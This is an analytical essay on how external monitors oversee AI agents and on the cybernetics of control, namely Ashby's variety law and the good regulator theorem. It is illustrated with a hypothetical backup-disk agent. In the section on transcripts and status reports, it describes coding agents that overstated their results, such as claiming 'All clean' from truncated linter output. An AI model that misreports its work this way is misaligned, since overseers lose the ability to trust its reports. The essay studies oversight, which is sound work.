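# Oversight of AI agents by external monitors and the limits of what agents report about themselves

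## Agents, monitors and status reports: the terms and the three questions

An AI agent is a software system, usually a language model with tools, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. Firms use agents to write and test code, handle bookings and payments, and look after computers. The person who set the goal seldom watches each action. They learn what the agent did partly from monitors, which observe the agent and can raise an alarm or stop it, and partly from what the agent writes about its own work. The theory on how far to trust monitors and agents' reports comes largely from computer security and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The measurements are much more recent, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

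### How one run goes

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act rather than only answer. Its working definition of an agent is software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line or a browser. A commercial coding assistant meets all three conditions, and so does a home-made script of a few dozen lines. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) emphasises feedback. An agent takes in observations, keeps track of the current state, chooses an action, and uses the result to decide what to do next. A scheduled script that deletes every file older than ninety days has a tool and a purpose, but it falls outside the survey's definition because nothing it finds on the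 disk changes its behaviour.

In a hypothetical case, a firm copies its computer systems to a backup disk every night. The disk is nearly full, so an administrator asks an agent to free up space without losing anything the firm needs. For each copy, the agent can delete it, keep it, or ask the administrator.

The harness is an ordinary program that surrounds the language model and runs the agent's loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) presents this loop as a short algorithm. The harness assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its stored memory, the list of tools and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model and adds the model's output to a list of messages. If the output is a tool call, meaning text that names a tool and gives its inputs, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the list. It then sends the list back to the model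 and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

For the backup agent, the model's first output might be a call to list the disk, which returns the names, sizes and dates of four hundred copies. The model then outputs a call to compute checksums for two copies that look alike. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, so identical files have identical checksums. The two checksums match, and the model outputs a call to delete the older copy. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, distinguishes tools that gather information from tools that cause side effects. Listing files and computing checksums only gather information, but deleting a copy has a side effect, which on a backup disk may be impossible to undo.

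Several hundred rounds later, the agent writes "old backups removed, remaining copies verified", and the run ends. In the loop that *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) carries over from coding agents to robots, the task ends when the model produces an output without a tool call, and the text of that output reports the outcome. Ark, the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), uses an explicit "finish" action to return the final response. In both designs, the model that chose the actions also writes the final report, and no step in the bare loop compares that report with the tool results earlier in the list.

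### The control loop

An agent's environment is everything outside it that its actions affect or that affects their results. For the backup agent, that includes the disk, the backup software, the administrator, the firm's lawyers, and any other agent that writes to the same disk. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent system by four components: the model, the harness, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates authority. They separate the model from the harness because changing the available commands can change the results even when the model stays the same. They also distinguish the people affected by the agent's actions from those who delegate authority to it. For example, the employees whose files are on the backup disk did not request the pruning and do not run it.

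The terms for describing how to keep such a situation within bounds come from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956). Essential variables are the quantities that must stay within limits for an organism to live or, more generally, for a situation to count as safe. A disturbance is anything that would push an essential variable out of its limits if nothing responded. In Ashby's simplest example, a water-bath with a thermostat, the essential variable is the temperature, which must stay between 36 and 37 degrees, and the disturbances include cold draughts and the addition of cold water. An automatic pilot has three essential variables (yaw, pitch and roll), and its disturbances include gusts, uneven engine thrust and passengers moving about the cabin.

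The controller is whatever chooses the actions that keep the essential variables in bounds. Ashby's word for it is "regulator"; he reserves "controller" for whoever sets the target, which on the backup disk would be the administrator. With that one change of name, his diagram looks like this:

```
disturbance ─────────────► environment ─────► essential variables
     │                          ▲
     └──────► controller ───────┘
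```

Each arrow is a channel through which one thing affects another. A disturbance reaches the essential variables through the environment unless the controller detects some sign of it and acts on the environment to cancel its effect.

The diagram shows a single pass. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the repeating version as sensing, decision-making and intervention, where each round of sensing also picks up the effects of the last intervention. This closely fits a language-model agent, whose sensors and actuators are, according to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), the inputs and outputs of its tool calls. Chin and colleagues add that sensing is nearly always partial. For example, a directory listing shows a file's age and size but not whether someone sued the firm this morning.

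### Eight situations on a backup disk

Three quantities must stay in bounds on the backup disk. Each of the firm's systems needs at least one copy it can be restored from. No file that the firm has a legal duty to preserve may be missing. The disk also needs room for tonight's backup, which rules out keeping everything. The agent meets eight kinds of situation.

| What the agent meets | Safe response | Reason |
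|---|---|---|
| A duplicate of another good copy | Delete | The other copy does the same job |
| A copy past its retention date, with newer good copies | Delete | It only takes up room |
| A corrupt copy, with good copies elsewhere | Delete | It can restore nothing |
| The last good copy of a system | Keep | Without it the system is beyond recovery |
| A file under legal hold (an order to preserve evidence) | Keep | Its loss breaks the order |
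| A full backup on which later partial backups depend | Keep | The later ones record only changes to it |
| A copy that the backup software is still writing | Keep | It will be a good copy once complete |
| A copy with no label and no known owner | Ask | Nothing on the disk settles what it is |

Several of these look the same in a directory listing. A half-written copy resembles a corrupt one. An old copy may be past its date or may be the last good copy, depending on whether the newer ones still open. Suppose the backup software has failed quietly for a month and produced files that restore nothing. That failure is a disturbance in Ashby's sense, because the agent must now keep a copy that was safe to delete, even though the copy itself hasn't changed.

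Asking has drawbacks too. An agent that asked about all four hundred copies would have left the user to do the work it had been given. Zhu and Cai list the ways human approval goes wrong: requests come too often, are too technical to follow, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and people fall into the habit of saying yes.

### Controllers and monitors

A monitor observes an agent and returns a verdict, such as allow, block, stop or alert, without doing the agent's task. A controller must come up with an action for whatever situation it meets, whereas a monitor only judges an action, or the record of one, that it receives. In the backup disk example, a monitor might intercept the agent's calls to the deletion tool and block any that would delete a file on the legal department's list. The agent would still have to work out which duplicates to remove.

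In practice, the roles of monitor and controller can overlap. A monitor that blocks a deletion keeps an essential variable in bounds, and to that extent it does part of the controller's work. A monitor that only sends an alert leaves that part to a person. The agent also has two roles. It is the controller of the disk, but for the monitor its actions are another source of disturbance, because a wrong deletion can do the same harm as a failed drive.

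The timing of a monitor's check matters as much as its verdict. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs a monitor on the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had used it for five months, over tens of millions of runs. The monitor checks actions after the agents take them, though a faster version could eventually check them beforehand. The delay may do little harm if an agent writes a bad line of code, since someone can still remove it. But if an agent deletes the last good copy of some data, an alert an hour later can help the firm find out whom to ask about the deletion but won't restore the copy.

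### Two senses of "external"

People who call for external oversight of agents can mean two things. One is oversight by a monitor that runs outside the agent's software and that the agent cannot change. An instruction in the backup agent's prompt to double-check every deletion does not qualify, but a rule in the storage service does, as long as the agent has no password that would let it edit the rule.

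The other is oversight by an outside assessor, a person or body independent of the developer that checks the developer's claims about its agents. Zhu and Cai use this distinction to grade their evidence. They accept a company's own announcements and safety documents as evidence that a system exists, of how it is meant to work and of what the company's tests found, but they warn that such documents typically lack independent replication and complete denominators (the total number of runs that produced the reported successes or failures).

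Either kind of independence can exist without the other. OpenAI's monitor is outside the coding-agent runs it reads, but OpenAI operates both the agents and the monitor, employs the teams that review the alerts, and supplied the figures. Conversely, an assessor with no ties to a developer might have only the agents' own accounts of their work to examine.

### Transcripts, outcomes and status reports

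The transcript is the record that the software around an agent keeps of the agent's tool calls, their results and the agent's messages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also includes the model's reasoning in its definition, as does OpenAI's *Trace grading*, which uses the word "trace" for the log. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent that books flights may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

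A status report is any statement by an agent about what it has done, how things stand, or its own condition. It is usually a sentence at the end of a run, but *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examines reports that agents give during a task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' complaints, sorts inaccurate accounts by whether they concern the agent's actions, the state of its surroundings, its tools, or the references it cites. A statement such as "I am confident in this result" instead concerns the agent's internal state, and no list of tool calls can show whether it is true.

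The backup run leaves behind a report, a transcript and a disk, and any two of them can disagree. The transcript may show a successful deletion when the storage service has only moved the file to a recycling area, which frees no space. The report may also contain claims that the transcript doesn't support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, and cut its output to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean," but the line showed only that the check had finished, not whether it had found errors. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked for an item-by-item check that a feature worked. The agent answered that ten of ten tasks were in place and the whole chain was complete. In the next message,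 the developer pasted an error showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed.

Both agents had done real work, but each claimed more than its work could support. "Remaining copies verified" could also claim too much, because it does not specify how the agent checked the copies. The agent may have restored every copy to a spare machine, compared checksums, or looked at the file sizes. Comparing checksums shows that a file has not changed, but not that it was usable to begin with.

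### The three questions

An agent can now work for hours and delegate parts of the job to subagents, which are other agents that each do one part and report back. The lead agent may see little of their work beyond those reports, and the person in charge then reads a report based on other reports. Zhu and Cai point out that dividing work this way can let one model's error pass through several roles and hide which component made the decisive choice.

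Must the controller or the monitor model the variety of the environment? Variety is the number of distinguishable states or responses, which is eight for the backup disk's situations and three for the agent's responses. Chin and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it manipulates, based on a theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970. In Ashby's own examples, a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry, whereas a tortoise's shell protects it from blows and bites in the same way. A storage service that refused every deletion for thirty days would work like the shell. Whether such a service would be enough for the firm depends on what the theorems require and what "model" means in them.

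Must the monitor be external to the agent, and the assessor external to the developer? A check inside the agent can use everything in the agent's context, including anything that misled the agent. Zhu and Cai do not count a critic as an external verifier if it is given the same misleading context as the agent it criticises, even if the critic is a separate program. The choice of assessor involves a similar trade-off, because the developer knows its agents best but has a stake in the results.

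What can a reader infer from an agent's final report? *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) concluded that the report is not a reliable proxy for what the agent did, but that doesn't settle the question. The administrator who reads "remaining copies verified" has to choose between accepting the claim, reading several hundred tool calls, and trying to restore a copy.

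## Variety: how many different responses a controller needs

The backup agent meets eight kinds of situation and has three ways to respond. The law of requisite variety, which Ashby proved in 1956, can help determine whether three can be enough. It sets a lower limit on how many different outcomes remain when a controller has fewer responses than there are disturbances. People often quote the law as the slogan "only variety can destroy variety", without the condition the proof depends on.

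### The table and the count

Ashby sets the problem up as a game. Player D, who stands for the disturbances, picks a row of a table. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The letter in the cell where they meet is the outcome. With its columns rearranged, the table he uses for the proof gives D nine moves and R three:

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
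| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

No letter occurs twice in the same column, which the proof requires. If R played α every time, D's nine moves would produce nine different outcomes. To get the same outcome in two different rows, R has to change columns.

Suppose R wants k as often as possible. R can get it in row 1 with α, in row 2 with β and in row 3 with γ. Each column contains only one k, so row 4 must produce a different outcome. Every other outcome can also occur in at most three rows, one for each column, so nine rows need at least three different outcomes. In general, with |D| disturbances and |R| responses, there are at least |D|/|R| distinct outcomes.

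A particular table may not let R reach this minimum. In this one, R can reduce the outcomes to five at best: k in three rows, h in two, j in two, and one each for rows 4 and 5, whose letters appear in no other row. Under this condition, good regulation therefore requires enough responses, but having enough doesn't guarantee it.

Ashby usually measures variety in bits, as a logarithm to base 2. Eight possibilities make 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can single out one of eight. Logarithms turn division into subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

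To apply this to the backup disk, we have to describe the outcomes in enough detail that no response gives the same outcome in two situations. If the agent always deleted the copy, the firm could lose any of eight different things depending on the situation, such as a spare duplicate, an expired copy, a corrupt file, its only means of restoring the payroll, or a piece of evidence. Suppose that keeping the copy and asking also give eight different outcomes each. Eight situations divided by three responses is 2.67, and the number of outcomes must be whole, so at least three distinct outcomes must remain. In bits, the calculation is 3 − 1.58 = 1.42.

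These three outcomes need not be failures. Losing a duplicate and losing a corrupt file are different events, but both free up space and do no harm. A fire that destroyed the disk every night would be a failure, even though it would leave no variety in the outcome. Ashby requires a thermostat to keep the temperature within close limits and requires those limits to be the desired ones, but the count concerns only the first requirement.

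### The entropy form

To show that the law is general and not just a trivial result of the table, Ashby gives a second proof. It uses entropy, the measure of average uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy takes into account how often each possibility occurs, whereas a plain count gives a daily nuisance and a once-in-a-century accident the same weight. With Ashby's later allowance for buffering, the result is:

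```
H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K
```

- H(E) is the uncertainty about the outcome, meaning the state of the essential variables.
- H(D) is the uncertainty about which disturbance will come.
- H(R) is the uncertainty about which response the controller will make, for someone who does not know the disturbance.
- H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who does know the disturbance. It is zero if the same disturbance always leads to the same response.
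- K is buffering, the amount of variety that the environment absorbs even if the response never changes.

The proof takes three steps:

```
H(D) + H(R|D)  =  H(R) + H(D|R)
H(D|R)         ≤  H(E|R) + K
H(R) + H(E|R)  ≤  H(R) + H(E)
```

The first line holds for any two quantities, because each side equals the uncertainty about D and R together. The third also holds in general, because learning the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome. Only the second line depends on an assumption. When K is zero, the assumption is that the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance once the response is fixed. This is the entropy version of the rule that no letter may occur twice in a column. Combining the lines gives the result.

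Buffering relaxes that rule. If an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, it can cover k rows for each response. The minimum number of outcomes then falls to |D|/(k|R|), and K is the logarithm of k. The tortoise's shell is a buffer, and so is a recycling area that holds deleted files for a month. During that month, someone can recover a deleted file whether it was a duplicate or the last good copy.

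The difference between H(R) and H(R|D) measures how much the response depends on the disturbance. Suppose the eight backup situations are equally common and the agent picks one of its three responses at random. Both terms are then 1.58 bits and cancel out. With no buffering, the minimum uncertainty about the outcome is the full 3 bits, the same as if the agent had only one response. If the situation fully determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and the minimum can fall to about 1.4 bits.

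Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* states this point as a separate law: a controller must also know which of its actions to select. It credits Aulin with adding the H(R|D) term, though the term already appears in Ashby's derivation. It also describes H(R|D) = 0 as complete knowledge, but the term measures only whether the response depends consistently on the situation. An agent that always deleted last good copies and always kept duplicates would also have an H(R|D) of zero, though it is wrong every time.

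### When many situations call for the same response

Ashby introduces the condition on columns only after showing a table that breaks it. With the columns rearranged, that table looks like this:

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | a | b |
| 2 | a | d | d | a |
| 3 | a | a | a | d |
| 4 | a | b | b | d |
| 5 | b | a | d | d |

If R's target is a, R can always reach it by playing α in the first four rows and β in the fifth, so two responses handle five disturbances. If D never plays 5, R can play α every time without looking at D's move. If the target is c, none of the four responses works, because the table contains no c. How many responses R needs, and whether the available ones are enough, therefore depends on the target.

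*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the same reference site, argues that a regulator needs at least as many counteractions as there are disturbances, because reacting the same way to two disturbances would leave two different values of the essential variables. This is correct when no column repeats a value, but wrong for the table above, where α leaves the same value four times.

The backup disk example also has repeats if outcomes are judged only by whether they are safe, because several situations call for the same response. Deleting is safe in three of the eight situations, keeping is right in four, and the agent should ask about the copy with no label. The agent needs one response for each of these three classes of situation, and it has three. A ninth kind of situation would not require a fourth response if deleting, keeping or asking were safe there too.

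Some situations also have more than one acceptable response, which can further lower the number of responses a controller needs. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler has whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar and doesn't know which of three guests is coming. Mr. A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs. B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr. C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B, so two drinks are enough for the three possible guests.

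The formula is little help in such cases. If the outcomes on the backup disk are just "safe" and "unsafe", deleting gives "unsafe" five times, so k is at least five and K is at least 2.32 bits. The minimum is then below zero, which rules nothing out. To find out whether three responses are enough, one has to check each situation for a safe response.

### Sensing the disturbance or only the error

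In the game, R sees D's move before choosing its own, which makes R a cause-controlled controller. A mouse that reaches its hole before the cat strikes, for example, has reacted to the threat itself. Ashby points out that this is possible only if the controller can finish acting before the outcome begins to form.

Many regulators get information about a disturbance only after it has begun to take effect. The thermostat in a water bath cannot detect someone approaching with a cold flask, so it reacts only when the water begins to cool. The body makes more red blood cells at high altitude because its tissues lack oxygen, and it would do the same if the lack had another cause. Ashby calls such regulators error-controlled, meaning that their only information about a disturbance comes from its effect on the essential variables.

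Ashby held that an error-controlled regulator cannot be perfect, because the better it works, the less information it receives. The steadier a thermostat keeps the temperature of the water, the less that temperature reveals about what is disturbing it. If the temperature never changed, the thermostat would have nothing to react to.

The table gives a stricter version of this argument. Suppose R must choose a column based only on the outcome, and two different disturbances led to the same outcome. R would then have chosen the same column for both, and that column would contain the same letter twice, which the condition forbids. Every disturbance must therefore lead to a different outcome, so R achieves no regulation, however many responses it has.

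In practice, error control is often good enough because many essential variables have intermediate states between safe and fatal. A land animal can become quite dehydrated and still recover if it drinks in time. Ashby explains that the regulator can use the information from small errors to prevent large ones.

This divides the backup agent's job into two parts. Free disk space shrinks gradually, so the agent can do well by waiting until it drops below a fifth and then deleting something. A file under legal hold is either present or missing, and an agent that learned about such files from the lawyers' complaints would learn too late, so it must check the list of legal holds before it acts. Keeping three good copies of each system adds intermediate states, because losing one copy is then a small error that leaves time to react.

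A monitor faces the same limit, with the agent's action as the disturbance. A monitor that reads a deletion command before the storage service runs it can still affect the outcome. If it reads the command afterwards, it can help only with errors that someone can still reverse, or with later errors.

### Does unlimited variety rule out control?

The law is a weak basis for arguing that no controller can keep an agent safe, because the same argument would apply to every agent with access to the open internet and to every person in daily life. The argument is that the environment has unlimited variety, any controller has a limited number of responses, and only variety can destroy variety.

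The first premise depends on what one counts. A one-gigabyte disk can be in two to the power of eight billion states, but changing one letter in a stored memo doesn't change whether the agent may delete the copy. Ashby insists that the essential variables and their acceptable states be set first, because without them there is nothing to regulate. Once they are set, most differences between disk states stop mattering, and the relevant variety is the number of classes of states that need different responses.

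He also warns that a first estimate of the variety may be too high because the disturbances are not independent. He calls such dependence a constraint, and says that discovering one can make an impossible regulation possible. Repetition is his main example. A water-bath that meets one of three disturbances at each of 400 moments in a year faces 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences. A machine with one response to each of the three disturbances produces the right sequence every time, without a separate plan for each sequence.

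The backup disk holds four hundred copies, each in one of eight kinds of situation, which gives up to 8⁴⁰⁰ sequences, a number more than 360 digits long. An eight-line rule covers them all, provided the agent reassesses each copy just before acting on it. If two copies are identical and no others exist, deleting one makes the other the last good copy. An agent that sorted all four hundred at the start and then followed its list could delete both.

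This reply assumes that someone has identified the classes correctly. Chin and colleagues note that people may not know the full variety of an environment in advance, especially where norms and beliefs change. A new kind of situation does no harm if one of the existing responses is safe and the agent selects it. The danger comes when the agent mistakes the new situation for a familiar one. In the month when the backup software failed quietly, an agent would have had the right response available but no sign that it was needed. If it had taken the newest files for good copies, it would have deleted the old ones that still worked.

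Having enough responses does not guarantee control, because the controller must also select the right one. Principia Cybernetica Web says that the more actions a controller can take, the harder it is to select the right one and the less likely a guess is to be correct. The controller therefore needs to know which action to select, a requirement the site treats as equivalent to the good regulator theorem. But the work of choosing doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of options. Ashby cites Shannon's finding that the fastest way to pick one item from many is to rule out half of them at each step, so about ten steps are enough for a thousand options. This works only if the controller can tell which half contains the right response.

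A controller can have every response it needs, know when to use each one, and still fail because it receives or sends information too slowly. Ashby also states the law in a form that covers this case, saying that a regulator can do no more regulating than its capacity as a channel of communication allows. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general reports at 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, with two bits to a letter. The general therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's ten million, and cannot regulate against all of the enemy's variety. Even with complete information about the enemy, the general could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

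The same arithmetic applies to an administrator who must approve deletions. If the agent proposes four deletions a minute and each takes two minutes to check, the administrator can check only one in eight. The agent must wait, or seven in eight deletions go through unchecked.

The argument fails as a general proof, but it leaves a limit. When a controller's capacity is fixed and the relevant disturbances exceed it, rearranging the controller's internals won't make it able to handle them all. For very large systems, Ashby advises getting close to this limit and choosing what to regulate. An ecologist, for example, might control viral infections and leave bacterial ones alone. Another option, which Ashby calls somewhat trivial, is to lower the standard for acceptable results. Restricting what the agent can do also helps, because it removes disturbances before anyone has to respond to them.

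### The law in recent writing on agents

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety, and they hold that the law concerns effective variety. A heating system that could warm a room in a blizzard will still fail if someone has configured it never to run at full power. This matches the entropy form, where H(R) depends on the responses the controller actually uses. If the backup agent's instructions discourage it from asking questions and it never asks, it will only delete or keep each unlabeled copy, so its H(R) is at most 1 bit even though it is capable of three responses.

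They also describe temporal variety, the ability to sense and act often enough. A thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would not control a room. In a real case they cite, the Swiss air force operated only during business hours in 2014, so Switzerland had to call on the French and Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. In another example, a guard who passes an entrance every three minutes leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to force it. A monitor that samples an agent's actions at regular intervals leaves similar gaps.

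These examples make useful distinctions but do not apply the theorem, because Chin and colleagues list no disturbances or responses for any system and count no outcomes. Some of their cases also involve a problem other than a lack of variety. They say that a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, but such a heater could have a thousand settings, all of them too cold. It needs more power. This is like Ashby's player who wants c from a table that contains no c.

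Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, go further and propose cybernetics as the missing science of long-running agents. They state the law without the condition on columns: the variety left in the output is at least the variety of the environment minus that of the regulator. The five-row table is a counterexample. With five disturbances and four responses, at least 0.32 bits of variety should remain, but none does, because R gets the outcome *a* every time.

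According to a design principle derived from the law, an agent can complete its tasks robustly only if its outputs and its internal states each have at least as much variety as the environment. The backup agent violates the literal version of this principle, because it has 1.58 bits of output for 3 bits of situations, yet its three responses are enough. The principle is much more plausible if the variety of the environment means the number of classes of situations that need different responses.

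Their separation of outputs from internal states is still useful. Ashby similarly distinguished sensory restrictions, like a driver's rain-covered windscreen, from motor restrictions, like a stuck rudder. A backup agent that sees only a directory listing is in the same internal state whether a copy is half-written or corrupt, though the two cases need opposite responses. Giving it more ways to delete files would not help, but a tool that shows which files are still open for writing would let it tell the two cases apart.

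Wang and colleagues use the principle to explain familiar failures. A coding agent that can only edit text cannot manage a build system, and an agent that can only click and type cannot drag and drop. A command-line agent that lacks the right command may resort to a dangerous workaround. These diagnoses are plausible, but one could reach them just by noticing the missing tool. The paper doesn't count the states of any agent or environment, so its explanations don't use the inequality.

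They anticipate the objection that cybernetics is too philosophical for engineers, and reply that their principles yield specific, falsifiable recommendations. Engineers can test whether a new tool or a better memory makes an agent more reliable, but the result would support or undermine only the recommendation, not the law of requisite variety. Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a statement about the possible arrangements in a rectangular table, and experiments can only supply the table.

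A proof about a particular agent using the law of requisite variety would need a list of the disturbances, the responses, the outcome of each combination and the outcomes that count as safe. Ashby too sometimes applied the law without such a list. He claimed that, under the law, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to one man-power, and added that the future would have to test whether this was true. The backup disk is simple enough for a complete list. For an agent with a browser and access to a firm's email, the law can prompt useful questions about missing tools, missing information and slow reactions, but without the list it cannot prove that control is impossible.

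## Model: what the good regulator theorem proves and what it does not

A controller with enough responses still has to pick the right one for each situation. Many writers on cybernetics hold that this takes a model of the environment, and they usually cite the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby's proof, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), shows only that a regulator of a certain kind always gives the same response to the same state. Yet they claimed to have changed model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone who designs a regulator, and they thought they had settled whether the brain models its environment ("it must").

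### The set-up and the proof

The theorem has three variables: the state of the system (S), the regulator's response (R), and the outcome (Z), which S and R determine together. Each state has a fixed probability. In the proof, a regulator is a list that gives the probability of each response in each state. Its response can therefore depend directly on the state, and can be random.

Conant and Ashby considered three tests of success: whether the outcome falls in a set of good events, whether its average error is small, and whether its entropy is small. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives the outcome, Z, a lower entropy.

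The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each state. "Simplest" here means only that the regulator makes no random choices that leave the outcome unchanged.

Suppose the backup agent meets only three kinds of copy, and can delete a copy, keep it, or compress it into a smaller file:

| What the agent meets | Probability | Delete | Keep | Compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
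| Duplicate | 1/2 | fine | clutter | clutter |
| Last good copy | 1/4 | loss | fine | fine |
| Corrupt copy | 1/4 | fine | clutter | clutter |

Suppose an agent deletes corrupt copies, keeps last good copies and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete each duplicate. The outcome is "fine" three times in four and "clutter" once in four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the agent deletes three-quarters of the duplicates, "fine" rises to seven in eight and the entropy falls to 0.54 bits. If it deletes all of them, the outcome is always "fine" and the entropy is zero.

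The general proof takes the same step. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the response whose outcome is more likely overall (or towards either, if they are equally likely) moves the two outcomes' probabilities further apart while their sum stays the same. This always lowers the entropy of the outcomes, because entropy is a concave function. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) splits the entropy into parts to show that the shift reduces the uncertainty between the two outcomes and leaves the other parts unchanged. But an optimal regulator already achieves the lowest possible entropy, so the supposition is false, and all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome.

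This argument still allows some randomness. The agent could toss a coin to choose between keeping and compressing each last good copy, because both are "fine". Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". Without the coin toss, the agent has one response per state, which completes the proof.

### Why a function is not yet a model

The optimal agent in the table deletes duplicates and corrupt copies and keeps last good copies. Conant and Ashby count that rule as a model because the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". In their abstract they go further and call the regulator isomorphic with the system, which would ordinarily mean a one-to-one correspondence, but the mapping in the proof can merge states. Here it merges duplicates with corrupt copies, so seeing only whether the agent deleted or kept the copy would remove 0.81 of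 the 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the situation.

The mapping can also send every state to the same response. Suppose the agent has a fourth response, moving the copy to a tape store that has plenty of room and can restore any file, and the outcome is "fine" in all three rows. An agent that moves every copy without looking at it then achieves zero entropy with no randomness. It meets both of the theorem's conditions, since a constant is a function, yet its responses carry no information about the disk. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

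Under the theorem's definition, a regulator that copies the state it sees into its output would count as a model of even the most complicated system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives this example and calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen on a mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby did recognize that "model" is hard to define. They considered examples ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, where only the connections are accurate, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They also granted that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions.

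A regulator that is "good" in the theorem's sense can still be unsafe, because an outcome can have very low entropy and be a failure, like the fire that destroys the disk every night. A safe controller needn't be optimal either. If the disk has room to spare, some clutter does no harm, so the agent that tosses a coin over duplicates is safe with an outcome entropy of 0.81 bits. The theorem doesn't apply to that agent, because another regulator achieves lower entropy.

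The theorem also leaves out many ordinary control systems. One reader of *A Straightforward Explanation* objected that a thermostat measures room temperature, which is Z, whereas the theorem's regulator takes S as its input. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", but a thermostat is still useful. A monitor that reads transcripts after the event works in much the same way.

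### Regulators that see only part of the system

The backup agent sees a directory listing and can at best infer the state of the disk from it. Wentworth extends the theorem to this case by giving the regulator an input instead of the state. If the state can be worked out exactly from the input, the original proof still holds, and the best response is again a function of the state.

When the input leaves some doubt about the system's state, he replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If two directory listings imply the same probabilities for every state of the disk, the same response is best for both, and a regulator that treated them differently would vary its response needlessly. The simplest optimal regulator's response therefore depends only on those probabilities, called the posterior distribution.

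Wentworth was unsure whether this held for entropy. A regulator maximizing expected utility can choose the best response to each input separately, but entropy depends on all the inputs together. Suppose an agent always gets "fine" after one listing and always gets "clutter" after another, equally common one. The outcome is certain once the listing is known, but overall it has one bit of entropy.

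*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) supplies the missing proof and also allows chance to affect the outcome after the regulator has acted. In the proof, a regulator that randomises between two actions after the same input gets a mixture of the outcome distributions that each action would produce alone. By concavity, always taking one of the two actions does at least as well as the mixture, and strictly better if the distributions differ. The same reasoning rules out different actions for inputs with the same posterior, unless the difference has no effect on the outcome, in which case it counts as needless complexity.

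These results imply only that the regulator behaves as if it worked out the probabilities, discarded the raw input and then decided. A lookup table with the right entry for every listing would behave the same way. *A Generalization* states that neither its own proof nor the original establishes anything about a regulator's internal structure beyond what the behaviour requires.

### A regulator that must remember before it knows its task

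Wentworth's main result does reach inside the regulator. He supposes that information arrives in two stages. The regulator observes something about the system and stores a summary, and only later does it learn which task it has to perform. He then shows that the summary must correspond exactly to the posterior distribution, given four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility.
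- It must carry the earlier information forward until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later tasks are varied enough. Whenever two early observations imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one possible task has different best responses to them.

Suppose the backup agent scans the disk overnight and learns only in the morning whether to free up space, restore the payroll or find a file for the lawyers. If two possible scans imply different probabilities that the payroll copy works, some morning request will call for different actions, so the agent's notes must differ. Keeping different notes for scans that imply the same probabilities about everything would take up storage for no benefit. The notes therefore match the sets of probabilities one to one, which is much closer to what people ordinarily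 mean by a model.

All four conditions matter. An agent that kept the entire directory listing in its prompt would not meet the storage condition, because the probabilities could be recovered from the listing even if the agent had never worked them out. A controller with one fixed duty fails the last condition. If the storage service's only task is to refuse deletions, it does not need to retain how likely the payroll copy is to work.

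### The internal model principle

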